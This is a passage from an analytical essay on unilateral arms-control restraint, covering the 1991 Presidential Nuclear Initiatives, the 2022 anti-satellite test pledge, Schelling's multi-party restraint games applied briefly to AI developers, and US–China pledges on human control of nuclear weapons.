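Collins was answering Jason Ralph, who agrees in *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999) that something like GRIT played a part in ending the military confrontation. Ralph argued that Washington held back partly because it doubted that Gorbachev could carry out his plans, and partly because it wanted the Soviet Union to become more liberal first. His first explanation fits 1985 quite well, since Gorbachev had been in office only a few months and a successor could easily have resumed testing.

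By the end of 1988, Western governments had many other reasons to think better of Gorbachev. He had allowed more open debate at home, signed a treaty in December 1987 abolishing a whole class of missiles, and just announced large troop cuts. The moratorium came before all of these and may have made some people readier to believe them. Nobody can separate its effect from theirs, so the claim that it helped later is plausible but not established.

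### A false response and no response

Nixon seemed to have succeeded where Gorbachev failed, but Gorbachev could at least tell how the other side had responded. He could detect and count the American tests, and decide each time whether to extend the moratorium again. When he eventually resumed testing, he had lost only 19 months of experiments. He learned from the American refusal what the administration wanted on testing, but not much about what it wanted in other areas. Reagan, who refused to stop testing, also signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. An initiator who meets with open refusal can try an initiative in a different area, as Osgood advised.

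A false response is more dangerous because it defeats GRIT's central safeguard and leads the initiator to take larger risks at the wrong time. A rival can easily fake reciprocation by signing an agreement without inspections. In the earlier example, the government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is cooperative. If every cooperative rival and nine in ten exploitative ones would sign such an agreement, a signature should raise that figure only to about 43%. A government that treats the signature as proof of good faith will badly overestimate the chance that its rival is cooperative.

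The United States escaped the worst consequences because, intentionally or not, it had followed Osgood's first rule and kept its nuclear deterrent, so a Soviet lead in biological weapons did not leave it helpless. The missile agreements of 1972 did not depend on trust created by the convention, because each side could use satellites to count the silos and submarines they covered. The Soviet Union also could not threaten anyone with weapons it denied having, which made them less useful.

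American restraint did nothing, however, to protect people from the Soviet programme. A germ that escapes from a laboratory can cause a weakest-link harm, which is one that any single party can cause however careful the others are. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and a government in Moscow admitted the plant's purpose only 13 years later.

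## The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and remove tactical nuclear weapons (short-range weapons meant for use on a battlefield or in a fight at sea) from its ships. He had not negotiated any of this with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev, whose 1985 halt to nuclear tests the United States had refused to join, matched most of the American steps eight days later. Bush and Boris Yeltsin, by then the leader of an independent Russia, added a second round in January 1992. These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives led to deeper cuts in nuclear weapons than any treaty had achieved.

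### Three weeks in September

Bush acted because of a coup attempt that began on 19 August 1991, when Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev in Crimea. They gave up within three days, but until then officials in Washington could not be sure who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. According to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, American intelligence noticed "anomalies" in the Soviet missile forces. Susan Koch, a former White House and Pentagon official, explains in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018) that short-range warheads caused particular worry because they were small, scattered and easy to move. By September, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also seemed likely to become independent and inherit the warheads on their territory.

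Washington probably overestimated the danger from tactical weapons. The Soviet army shared the American fear, and Corin notes that by early 1991 it had already brought its tactical weapons back to Russia from every republic except those three. But Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, mention a failed attempt by an opposition movement in Azerbaijan to seize nuclear weapons.

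Bush asked his advisers for proposals in early September and had a package about three weeks later. He could move this fast because some senior officials had wanted to get rid of these weapons for years. Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had commissioned a study that found nuclear artillery expensive, unreliable and largely obsolete now that conventional weapons were so accurate. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser, had wanted nuclear cruise missiles off ships since the mid-1980s.

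The resistance came mostly from civilians at the Pentagon. Paul Wolfowitz, who ran its policy staff, had strongly opposed scrapping nuclear artillery, and Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, thought that nuclear weapons based abroad reassured allies and deterred attacks on them. A small group prepared the package, and the State Department joined only at the last moment. Accounts differ on who wanted the deepest cuts. Sokov and Potter report that the Joint Chiefs would have eliminated all of the navy's tactical nuclear weapons, but that Pentagon civilians insisted on keeping many cruise missile warheads in storage. Corin writes that Bush cut deeper than the Joint Chiefs had advocated, though Corin may be referring to their earlier proposals.

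A treaty would have been too slow. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited long-range weapons, had taken roughly a decade to negotiate. The two governments signed it in July 1991, but it did not enter into force until December 1994. In July 1990 NATO had called for a negotiated agreement to eliminate nuclear artillery in Europe, and more than a year later the shells were still in place. The Soviet Union dissolved three months after Bush spoke, so any negotiations begun with it then would have had to be finished with a successor government.

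### What the two sides announced

Bush combined his own steps with a list of things he wanted the Soviet Union to do.

| Weapons | Bush's step, 27 September | Bush's request to Moscow | Gorbachev's answer, 5 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical weapons launched from the ground | Destroy all | Destroy all, including air-defence warheads and nuclear mines | Destroy all shells, missile warheads and mines; store air-defence warheads and destroy some |
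| Tactical weapons on ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Remove all, destroy many and store the rest | Do the same | Remove all, destroy some and store the rest |
| Weapons for other tactical aircraft | Cancel a planned missile | None | Put all of them in storage if the United States does too |
| Long-range weapons on alert | Stand down all bombers and the missiles that START would eliminate | Stand down the missiles that START would eliminate | Stand down all bombers and 503 missiles |
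| New long-range missiles | Cancel two mobile missiles | Keep mobile missiles at their bases and develop only one new type, with a single warhead | Cancel a small mobile missile and keep rail-based ones at their bases |
| Nuclear tests | None | None | Stop for one year |

Bush's steps did not depend on the Soviet response. The only parts that needed Soviet agreement were talks on matters such as warhead safety, and a proposed deal to eliminate land-based missiles with multiple warheads. American officials explained in private that the deal was also a way to remove nuclear weapons from Ukraine and Kazakhstan, because all the long-range missiles there carried multiple warheads.

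An American team flew to Moscow on 5 October to persuade the Soviet government to reciprocate. Soon after it landed, the Foreign Ministry handed the team's leader the text of the speech Gorbachev was about to give. Koch writes that the response was faster and more positive than even the most optimistic American official would have predicted.

Some of Gorbachev's pledges had little substance. Soviet bombers were not routinely on alert, so standing them down changed nothing. The CIA noted in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* (1991) that the 503 missiles included some the Soviet Union had already deactivated. Gorbachev also promised to cut strategic warheads to 5,000 instead of the 6,000 that START allowed, but the Soviet Union could not have maintained 6,000.

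The promises on tactical weapons were much more substantial. On 29 October Gorbachev gave Bush a paper with deadlines for destroying them: 1995 for the navy's share, 1996 for air-defence warheads, 1998 for mines, and 2000 for artillery shells and missile warheads (Chernyaev (1991), in *Excerpt from the Anatoly S Chernyaev Diary*). In November, the CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) estimated that the pledges would eliminate almost 75% of Soviet tactical warheads, but doubted that Gorbachev could carry them out.

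By January 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed. In his State of the Union address on 28 January, Bush cancelled or limited more long-range weapons, including the B-2 bomber, which he capped at 20 aircraft. Yeltsin replied the next day. He confirmed Gorbachev's promise to destroy all the ground forces' nuclear shells, missile warheads and mines, and gave figures for cuts that Gorbachev had left vague. Russia would destroy half its air-defence warheads, a third of its naval tactical warheads and half its air-launched tactical weapons. He also stopped production of two types of bomber.

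Both sides refused to make painful concessions. The Soviet Union put no limits on its road-mobile missiles. The United States would not withdraw its bombs from Europe, renounce the first use of nuclear weapons or join the Soviet Union in eliminating all naval tactical weapons. The 1963 thaw had similarly slowed once the superpowers ran out of steps that were easy for both.

### How many weapons?

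According to Koch, the US stockpile of active and inactive warheads fell 49%, from 21,392 in December 1990 to 10,979 in December 1994. She thinks the initiatives were largely responsible, but they cannot explain all of the drop. Corin cites estimates by the Princeton researcher Joshua Handler that American tactical weapons fell from 7,165 in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001. That reduction of about 5,500 is roughly half the total drop, and it took place over a longer period. The rest presumably came from long-range warheads, some of which Bush's decisions affected, and from older systems that the United States was already retiring.

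The total for both countries is much less certain, because Moscow has never published how many tactical weapons the Soviet Union had. Handler estimated that Moscow had between 15,000 and 21,700 in 1991 and 3,590 in 2001. Adding the American reduction to that decline gives a combined cut of between 16,900 and 23,600. Corin's often-repeated estimate of perhaps 17,000 weapons withdrawn from service is at the bottom of that range. Sokov and Potter say at least 25,000, which is above it, but they wrote in 2018 and may be including reductions after 2001.

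Even the American records are inconsistent. Handler found that the United States had promised to destroy its entire stock of 850 warheads for the Lance, a short-range missile, but government documents showed that it had dismantled 1,170 Lance warheads by 1997.

### Why Moscow responded

Bush told Gorbachev about the speech beforehand. James Collins, the senior American diplomat in Moscow, briefed Gorbachev on the morning of 27 September, and Bush telephoned him later that day. Gorbachev was somewhat cautious but positive, and he let Bush say publicly that he was optimistic about the Soviet response. Bush also called the leaders of Britain, France and Germany, as well as Yeltsin, with whom he had never discussed an arms control initiative before.

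Bidgood and Revill suggest that this personal contact may have helped, and they advise governments to raise an initiative privately before announcing it. The advice is sensible, but 1991 is weak evidence for it. Gorbachev had only a few hours' notice, less than the day's notice he gave Reagan in 1985. The bigger change since 1985 was in the relationship. The two governments had just signed START and worked together against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, so Gorbachev had less reason to suspect a publicity stunt.

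Chernyaev recorded that many senior politicians and officers still doubted that the proposal was genuine and had to be persuaded. The potential savings were probably one of the better arguments. In mid-October, a Communist Party official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11,033 million roubles, which Bidgood and Revill call a significant portion of the military budget. They convert this to about $263 million, but the implied rate of 42 roubles to the dollar may greatly understate what the money could buy at home. The armed forces would not accept every cut to save money. The leadership seriously considered eliminating all its nuclear bombers, but the defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, a former air force officer, rejected the idea.

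Gorbachev also needed to get warheads out of the other republics. Koch points out that those governments might have been reluctant to hand over weapons that would enlarge Russia's arsenal. They had less reason to object if Russia would destroy the weapons under a reciprocal arrangement with the United States. If she is right, Bush's step made it easier to remove the warheads, whether or not it made anyone in Moscow more trusting.

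Finally, CIA analysts thought Gorbachev responded so quickly and broadly mainly to show the United States that he was still in charge after the coup.

Bush's speech almost certainly determined when the Soviet Union acted, since Gorbachev followed the American list closely and replied in just over a week. It is harder to say whether the speech caused the cuts themselves. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian member of parliament and arms control specialist, said in 1999 that the weapons would have become obsolete and Russia would have dismantled them anyway. Sceptics say the same of the American weapons. But Sokov and Potter observe that by the mid-1990s Russia had come to value tactical weapons much as NATO had during the cold war, as a counterweight to stronger conventional forces. The timing of the 1991 pledges therefore seems to have mattered, because a Russian government that had made no promises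 by the mid-1990s might have replaced many of the old warheads instead of scrapping them.

### Was this GRIT?

Bush's speech looks like a textbook example of a graduated unilateral initiative. He announced the steps publicly, carried them out without waiting for a promise in return, told the Soviet Union which responses he would welcome and kept enough long-range weapons to deter an attack. Each side went further in January after seeing what the other had done. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* reports that the historian Raymond Garthoff called it a time when the arms race ran in reverse. Osgood had hoped for such a reversal thirty years earlier.

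But Bush began with the largest step, although Osgood wanted the early steps to be small. Bush could do this because he was not depending on a response. GRIT is meant for situations in which holding back alone (*S*) is worse than mutual racing (*P*), which makes going first risky. For most of these weapons, the American government had decided that *S* was better than *P*. It would rather scrap its artillery shells alone than keep them while the Soviet Union kept its own. A party with those payoffs should hold back however little it trusts its rival, as long as it also prefers mutual restraint to exploiting a restrained rival. The American cuts therefore had no mutual-adoption requirement, and there was no deadlock to break.

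The United States had several reasons to want the weapons gone. The cold war had ended, and precise conventional weapons had just performed well in the Gulf War. NATO allies were less and less willing to host new nuclear missiles and shells. With the federal deficit at about $200 billion, Bush asked his advisers whether "there was anything we could do militarily to save money" and acknowledge a changed world. Earlier that September, the Senate had voted against funding the two mobile missiles and the bomber missile that he cancelled. Scowcroft told NATO's secretary general that the version of the bomber missile planned for Europe was "a terrible program".

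The initiative was therefore only weak evidence of American goodwill. A hostile American government might well have scrapped obsolete artillery too, especially if it expected a rival with two or three times as many tactical weapons to do the same. The Soviet officers who doubted Bush's sincerity had reasonable doubts. The episode shows that two governments can disarm quickly when each would benefit from doing so anyway, and that an announcement can help them do it at the same time. It provides little evidence on whether a concession can win over a suspicious rival that has something to lose.

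It is also debatable who went first. The coup made Bush act, but the National Security Archive (2016), which published the declassified documents, points out that he took up proposals Gorbachev had made years before. His speech could therefore be called a very late response to Soviet initiatives, though that seems to give the earlier proposals too much credit.

A smaller exchange fits Osgood's pattern better. In October 1991, Gorbachev unilaterally halted nuclear tests for one year, although Washington had not asked him to and Bush had told him that the United States was reluctant to limit testing. Bidgood and Revill cite the physicist Frank von Hippel's view that the halt, which Yeltsin extended, prompted members of Congress from both parties to propose an American moratorium. Bush signed it into law in October 1992. The same kind of step had failed with Reagan, but this time Congress responded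 despite the president's reluctance.

### Bush and risk

*Following START* (Fuhrmann and Early, 2008) explains the initiatives by Bush's willingness to take risks, which may seem odd if they required so little sacrifice. The paper derives predictions from five theories of how governments make decisions and compares them with what happened. Prospect theory's predictions fit best. In this theory, which psychologists developed from experiments on choice, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point and take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. For example, many people would choose a certain gain of $500 over an even chance of gaining $1,000, but would choose an even chance of losing $1,000 over a certain loss of $500.

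The theory suggests that in 1991 Bush saw the Soviet collapse as a threatened loss of control over thousands of warheads, and so took a risk that he would have refused in calmer times. The Soviet Union might have accepted the American cuts without reciprocating, or allies might have felt abandoned. This helps to explain why Bush overrode Cheney's doubts and acted within weeks. Military obsolescence alone does not explain the timing, because officials had considered parts of the package for years without adopting them.

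However, prospect theory predicts risk-taking only if Bush was thinking mainly about losses, and the evidence from his own words is mixed. He worried about the security of Soviet weapons, but in his speech he described "an unparalleled opportunity", which suggests he was thinking about a gain. The risk also seems modest, since according to Koch the United States would have been content with the cuts even if Moscow had done nothing. Most plausibly, years of military and budgetary change made the weapons dispensable, while the coup and Bush's temperament determined how boldly and how soon he gave them up.

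### The price of informality

Bush and Gorbachev moved quickly by leaving out the inspections, definitions and data exchanges that make treaties slow. Satellites can show whether bombers are standing ready beside a runway, but not whether a ship has a nuclear warhead on board. At first the two governments sent each other detailed progress reports, but the Russian reports became less informative and the exchange eventually stopped. From 1997 Russia and NATO shared data on the percentages they had cut, but that also ended after NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999.

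The two governments also disagreed about what they had promised. Both had said they would move some naval weapons to "central storage". The Americans took this to mean sites far from the ships and aircraft that could use the weapons. The Russians took it to mean any site run by the 12th Main Directorate, the defence ministry department that guards nuclear weapons, and some of those sites were at naval bases. In 2007 the directorate's head, General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, said that Russia no longer kept tactical weapons on its ships but could put them back if necessary. Each government could honestly believe it had kept its word, and Wu and Axelrod's contrite player cannot repair that kind of misunderstanding.

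The United States finished its reductions in 2003, five years later than planned, mostly because it lacked the capacity to dismantle warheads faster. Russia's record is less clear. In April 2004 Russian diplomats said that their country had cut its tactical weapons by 75% and had almost completed its commitments. Six months later the Foreign Ministry described the initiatives as a goodwill gesture that did not bind Russia. Verkhovtsev said in 2007 that the presidents' statements had required a cut of only 64%, so Russia had done more than it promised. Nobody outside Russia can check either percentage, because they have no starting number.

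Sokov and Potter think Russia probably finished its cuts two or three years after disowning the obligation to make them. If so, it presumably kept cutting because it did not want most of the weapons. In February 2018 the Foreign Ministry changed its position again and said that the initiatives "remain fully relevant for us today". That same year, Koch found that several Russian officials had denied any continuing political obligation, and that many reportedly saw the initiatives as a reminder of a time when their country was weak.

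In October 1991 Gorbachev proposed talks on a binding, verifiable agreement on tactical weapons, but the United States was not ready for them and the Soviet Union soon dissolved. A treaty would have helped with definitions and inspections, but it might never have taken effect. The United States and Russia turned only one part of the initiatives, the elimination of land-based missiles with multiple warheads, into a treaty, START II, and it never entered into force.

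Koch reports that the officials she interviewed for a 2012 study all considered the initiatives a success, because they got more from Moscow than they had expected. That judgement is fair, since the main benefit of the initiatives did not depend on Russian honesty. But it would be a poor argument for accepting the same informality where cheating could endanger the initiator.

Later attempts to copy the method had little success. In 2001 President George W. Bush cited his father's example when he proposed deep cuts in long-range weapons without a formal agreement, but Vladimir Putin wanted a treaty, and they agreed to a very short one in 2002. When the Senate approved the New START treaty on long-range weapons in 2010, it required the president to seek verifiable negotiations on tactical weapons, which Koch reads as opposition to another informal exchange. Russia rejected further cuts that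 President Obama proposed in 2013.

Russia has partly reversed its withdrawal. It had brought back all its tactical weapons from other countries by the spring of 1992, but in 2023 Putin announced that it had begun moving some to Belarus. Gorbachev and Yeltsin had not ruled out keeping bombs for aircraft there. Deploying warheads for ground-launched missiles would contradict their promise to destroy all such weapons, but the initiatives give other governments no right to inspect what Russia has deployed. Bidgood and Revill noted in 2026 that there were still no binding limits on tactical weapons. New START expired that February, leaving only an informal Russian offer to stay within its ceilings for a year.

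## The 2022 pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests

In the earlier cases, one superpower took a step and mainly wanted a response from the other. The United States sought a broader response on 18 April 2022, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced that it would stop conducting destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite tests and called on all other countries to do the same. In these tests, a missile launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft hits and destroys a satellite. By January 2025, 37 other countries had made the same pledge, but Russia and China had not.

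### What the United States gave up

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* reports that US Space Command counted more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris that day, and that seven people on the International Space Station sheltered in their capsules. The following June, the station had to move to avoid some of the debris. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* reports that China's 2007 test created over 3,500 trackable pieces, more than 2,500 of which were still in orbit 18 years later.

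The United States had good reasons to stop these tests regardless of what other countries did. As the Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out, the country relies heavily on satellites, and since the cold war it had never said it intended to field a missile dedicated to destroying them. Such missiles also have limited military value. Everyone can see who fired one, the debris threatens the attacker's own satellites, and destroying one satellite achieves little against a network of hundreds. The pledge also leaves the United States free to develop these missiles and to use them in a war.

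An exploitative government could therefore have made the same pledge, so it was a weak signal of good intentions, like Bush's decision to scrap his nuclear artillery. But other countries could easily check compliance. The State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022), and the fragments of a destroyed satellite are very hard to hide.

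### Who joined

American officials timed Harris's speech to influence a new UN working group on threats in space, SpaceNews reported. Canada made the pledge in May, on the first day the group met. Arms Control Today's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022) reports that New Zealand joined in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October. By August 2023, all 27 members of the European Union had joined.

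The American step almost certainly caused these responses, since the countries adopted the same commitment within months and at American urging. Their promises changed very little in practice, because only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever run such tests, and of those four only the United States has made the pledge. Some of the other promises may matter more later, since France and Britain both showed interest in 2025 in weapons that could be used against satellites (Raju 2026, *Space security governance*).

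The United States also took the idea to the UN General Assembly, which in December 2022 called on all countries to make the commitment. SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests* gives the vote as 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia, China, Iran and Cuba were among the countries that voted against it, and India and Pakistan abstained. The resolution is not binding, and most of the governments that voted for it have not made the pledge themselves.

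Satellite companies had a more direct interest in keeping orbits free of debris. In November 2023, 26 of them signed a statement of support, including Axiom Space, which organises private astronaut missions, and Planet, which photographs the Earth from hundreds of satellites. By January 2025 the statement had 54 signatories from 17 countries. Sarah Erickson argues, in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, that this support makes it easier for more governments to adopt the commitment. The support does not seem to have changed the position of Russia or China.

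No country appears to have destroyed a satellite with a missile since November 2021, but that is weak evidence that the pledge works. In 2022, Arms Control Today reported that the Secure World Foundation had counted 16 destructive tests of all kinds since 1968, or about three per decade. If tests happened at random at that rate, a five-year gap would occur about one time in five without any pledge.

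### Why Russia and China stayed out

Russia and China say they want binding rules, above all a treaty against placing weapons in orbit. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026), critics of the pledge at the UN argued during talks in July 2026 that a ban on testing is too narrow because it does not cover developing, deploying or using the missiles, or other threats such as weapons based in space.

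Missile defence strengthens the objection. Interceptors designed to hit warheads use nearly the same technology as anti-satellite missiles, and a satellite can be the easier target because it follows a predictable path and has no decoys. An interceptor that can carry its payload 2,000 km across the Earth can typically lift it to an altitude of about 1,000 km, which is high enough to reach many satellites. The United States used a missile defence interceptor to destroy a satellite in 2008. Because the United States can keep the pledge and still improve the technology by testing interceptors against missiles, Russia and China could reasonably think that it had given up very little.

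Russia and China have less reason to complain that the pledge would stop them from learning how to destroy a satellite, because both have already done it. They may be refusing to join partly to keep something to trade for limits on American missile defences, which have worried them for decades.

Russia has a competing pledge, not to be the first to place weapons in space, and has brought it to the General Assembly every year since 2014. UN General Assembly First Committee's *28th meeting* (2022) records votes on resolutions for both pledges, held on the same afternoon. The American resolution passed by 154 to 8 and the Russian one by 123 to 50, with each country voting against the other's. Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa voted for both. The United States objects that the related Russian and Chinese draft treaty does not properly define a weapon in space or provide a robust way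 to check compliance. This is a real difficulty, since a satellite that can repair another can also disable it.

The Lowy Institute article concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little that it values. If so, better reassurance would not be enough, because each side is asking the other to give up something it wants to keep.

### After the pledge

The dispute worsened in January 2025, when President Trump ordered a missile defence system, later named Golden Dome, with planned interceptors in orbit. China and Russia jointly condemned it that May. They had already voted against the American resolution in 2022, but Golden Dome gave them a new reason to demand a treaty on weapons in orbit first.

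In October 2025 Italy told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it saw "a concrete opportunity in the future" for a treaty banning these tests, but it did not offer a draft (Bencini, 2025, *Cluster III*). *A Results Oriented and Form Flexible Approach to PAROS* (VCDNP, 2026), from a Vienna research centre, also suggests that countries may trust each other enough, and be able to check compliance well enough, for a binding ban. Without Russia, China and India, such a treaty would mostly bind countries that have never run a test, though it would make it harder for the United States to resume testing.

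The United States has lost interest in promoting its own pledge. The United States' *Thematic Discussion on Outer Space* (2025), prepared for the same day as Italy's proposal, criticised the UN's "narrow focus" on legally binding measures against weapons in space. In July 2026 the United States offered the UN seven proposals for responsible behaviour in orbit, and none of them mentioned the pledge. Any president could drop it, since Congress has never made it law. In October 2026 Russia again proposed legal obligations against placing weapons in space, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе* (2026).

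The competition has also moved to weapons in space, which the pledge does not cover because it applies only to missiles launched from the Earth or its atmosphere. According to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026), an American admiral said in December 2026 that China had used a weapon from space for the first time and had tried to hide it. The US Air Force secretary confirmed that the United States was testing weapons in space too.

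### The smallest group that gains

In the two-party games described earlier, a party that holds back alone loses if its rival races. With many parties, some may gain by holding back together even if the rest refuse. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, worked out when this happens. The hockey players in his title went without helmets because the others did, although one of them said nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one.

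Schelling extended the prisoner's dilemma to any number of parties. Each party does better by not holding back, whatever the others do, but benefits when more of the others hold back. He used *k* for the size of the smallest group whose members are better off if they all hold back than if nobody does, even if no one else joins them.

Suppose there are ten parties. Each party that holds back loses 3 but gives every party, including itself, a benefit of 1. If *m* parties hold back, each of them gets *m* − 3 and each of the others gets *m*.

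| Parties holding back | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each outsider | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 7 | – | 9 |

Three parties only break even, so *k* is 4. But a group of four is not stable on its own. A member that leaves saves 3 and loses only the 1 it got from its own restraint, so it gains 2, whatever the group's size. If every member reasons this way, the group collapses.

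A conditional promise can prevent this. If the four agree to hold back only as long as all four do, a member has a reason to stay, because leaving gets it 0 instead of 1. But the condition has to match the size of the group. If seven parties agree to continue as long as at least four take part, one can leave and get 6 instead of 4, because the other six carry on. If all ten make their promises depend on everyone else's, each has to choose between 7 and 0. Stricter conditions like this give each party a stronger reason to stay, but they also make the group easier to break up, since a single refusal here cancels the whole arrangement.

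In 1985, Congress barred American tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. The following year, Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban. Harris's pledge had no such condition, so Russia and China could refuse to join without risking a return to American tests.

Schelling also noticed that when too many parties commit to restraint, the rest can have no reason to join. Once seven parties have promised unconditionally to hold back, the other three get 7 each by staying out, the same as they would get if all three joined. An initiator that wants everybody to take part should therefore make its later steps conditional, as in Osgood's plan, even if its first step is not.

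Another solution is to give some of the benefits only to members. If outsiders got nothing in the example, a member that left a group of four would drop from 1 to 0. Nobody can reserve clean orbits for the countries that keep them clean, but governments could, for instance, favour those countries when buying launches or sharing tracking data.

The anti-satellite pledge did not really test whether unilateral restraint can open coordination between rivals. The United States seems to have gained from stopping its destructive tests even if no other country did. Most of the countries that followed had nothing to give up. Russia, China and perhaps India would have had to give something up, and they did not join.

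### When one holdout is enough

Sometimes the number of parties who don't hold back matters more than the number who do. Schelling's example is whaling. If enough ships hunt without limit, the others cannot save the whales, however many hold back. He also imagined a harbour that clogs when more than 40 ships use it at once. If 100 shipowners have one ship each, 90 can solve the problem by sailing only a third of the time, so that 30 of their ships join the other 10 in the harbour. With 120 owners, all must take part.

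When *k* equals the total number of parties, restraint is not worthwhile unless every party takes part. This is true of a weakest-link harm, one that any single party can cause, if a holdout is certain to cause it, because the others give something up and suffer the harm anyway. Space debris is different because each canceled test means less debris, although one bad test can still do a great deal of damage.

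Partial restraint can still be valuable if the holdout might not cause the harm. Suppose that each of ten AI developers has a 10% chance of causing a disaster unless it holds back. If none holds back, the chance of at least one disaster is 65%. If nine hold back, the chance falls to 10%.

Restraint may even be easier to sustain in this case. Suppose each of ten developers would lose 50 in a disaster and gives up 3 by holding back. If the other nine are all careless, one developer's restraint lowers the total risk by only about 4 percentage points, which is worth about 2 to it. If the other nine all hold back, its restraint removes the last 10 points, which is worth 5. Whenever at least five of the others hold back, a developer gains by joining them and loses by leaving. This is the assurance game with many players, and it needs no penalties once enough of them have joined. But it depends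 on every developer fearing the disaster and judging the odds correctly, because any developer that thinks its own system is safe will carry on.

AI can cause harms of all these kinds. The harms from fraud, bad medical advice and faulty software mostly add up, so each careful developer reduces the total. A safety policy that some companies copy from another can therefore help even if others ignore it. Competitive pressure to release models early is more like whaling, because a few patient companies cannot relieve it while enough rivals keep rushing. Losing control of a very capable system is probably closest to the example with the 10% risks.

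The clearest weakest-link case is a developer that publishes a model able to help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Once anyone can download the model, other developers can no longer keep that help from people by refusing it themselves. The effect is the same if someone steals such a model and posts it online, so careful developers also depend on each other's security.

Even here, a small group can gain time. If only three developers can build such a model, restraint by all three is enough until a fourth catches up. Others can use the delay to prepare vaccines and better defences, but the group has to bring in each new developer before that developer catches up.

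## Human control of nuclear weapons and the US–China talks on AI, 2022–2026

In 2022 the United States promised that people would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this together in Lima in November 2024, although China never joined the American pledge on anti-satellite tests, also from 2022. The promise on nuclear weapons seems to be the only pledge about AI that one of the two rivals made first and both later shared. In 2026 Xi and President Trump agreed on a dialogue about AI, a channel for reporting incidents and, according to the American side, a rule about AI in military operations.

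### The promise of 2022

Britain made the promise shortly before the United States did. In June 2022 it said in a defence strategy that political leaders would keep control of its nuclear weapons however the armed forces used AI. At the end of July, in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to keep people in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In October the Biden administration repeated this in its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out American nuclear policy, and promised to keep a human "in the loop".

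None of the three governments made its promise conditional on what other countries did. The most direct public invitation came on 2 May 2024, when Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, said that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia.

The promise required governments to give up very little. No president wants a computer to take over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the officers who want AI mostly want it to sort through warning data and draw up options. General Anthony Cotton, who led American nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would help commanders decide but must never decide for them. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack gives up slightly more by making the promise, since an automatic system could retaliate after their deaths. Soviet planners considered such a system during the cold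 war, but the one they built, Perimeter, still left the last step to officers in a bunker.

As a signal, the promise therefore has the same weakness as Bush's 1991 cuts. If automated launch is dangerous mainly to the country that relies on it, the United States would keep people in charge whether or not China did the same.

A rival can't check a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, because nuclear command systems are among the most secret that any country has. Even an inspector who watched an officer turn a key in a launch drill would not learn how much software had shaped the warning the officer was acting on. Congress put a similar principle into a defence act at the end of 2024. That may help American officials hold each other to it, but it doesn't give Beijing a way to check that they do.

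### The declaration China did not endorse

In February 2023, at a conference on military AI in The Hague, the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The first version repeated, almost word for word, the promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and presented it as something every state should do. The United States dropped that sentence when it reissued the text in November with the first group of endorsing countries. Most of those countries have no nuclear weapons, so American diplomats may have thought the sentence would make endorsements harder to get.

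The final declaration's ten measures include reviewing new systems for legality, having senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, training operators, testing systems thoroughly, and being able to switch off one that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspections. The United States also needed to change little to follow it, because a Pentagon directive revised the month before the first version already required much of the same.

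Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but not China or Russia. The anti-satellite pledge had similarly drawn American allies but not the main rivals. China did support a vaguer "call to action" from the same conference in The Hague, so it was willing to discuss the subject. It may have objected to endorsing a text that Washington had written, though it also declined the "blueprint" that about 60 countries supported at a second conference, in Seoul in September 2024, which restored the nuclear sentence. In February 2026 both the United States and China declined to sign the declaration of a third conference, in Spain.

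### Lima

On 16 November 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House published this wording in its account of the meeting, and the Chinese account included a similar statement.

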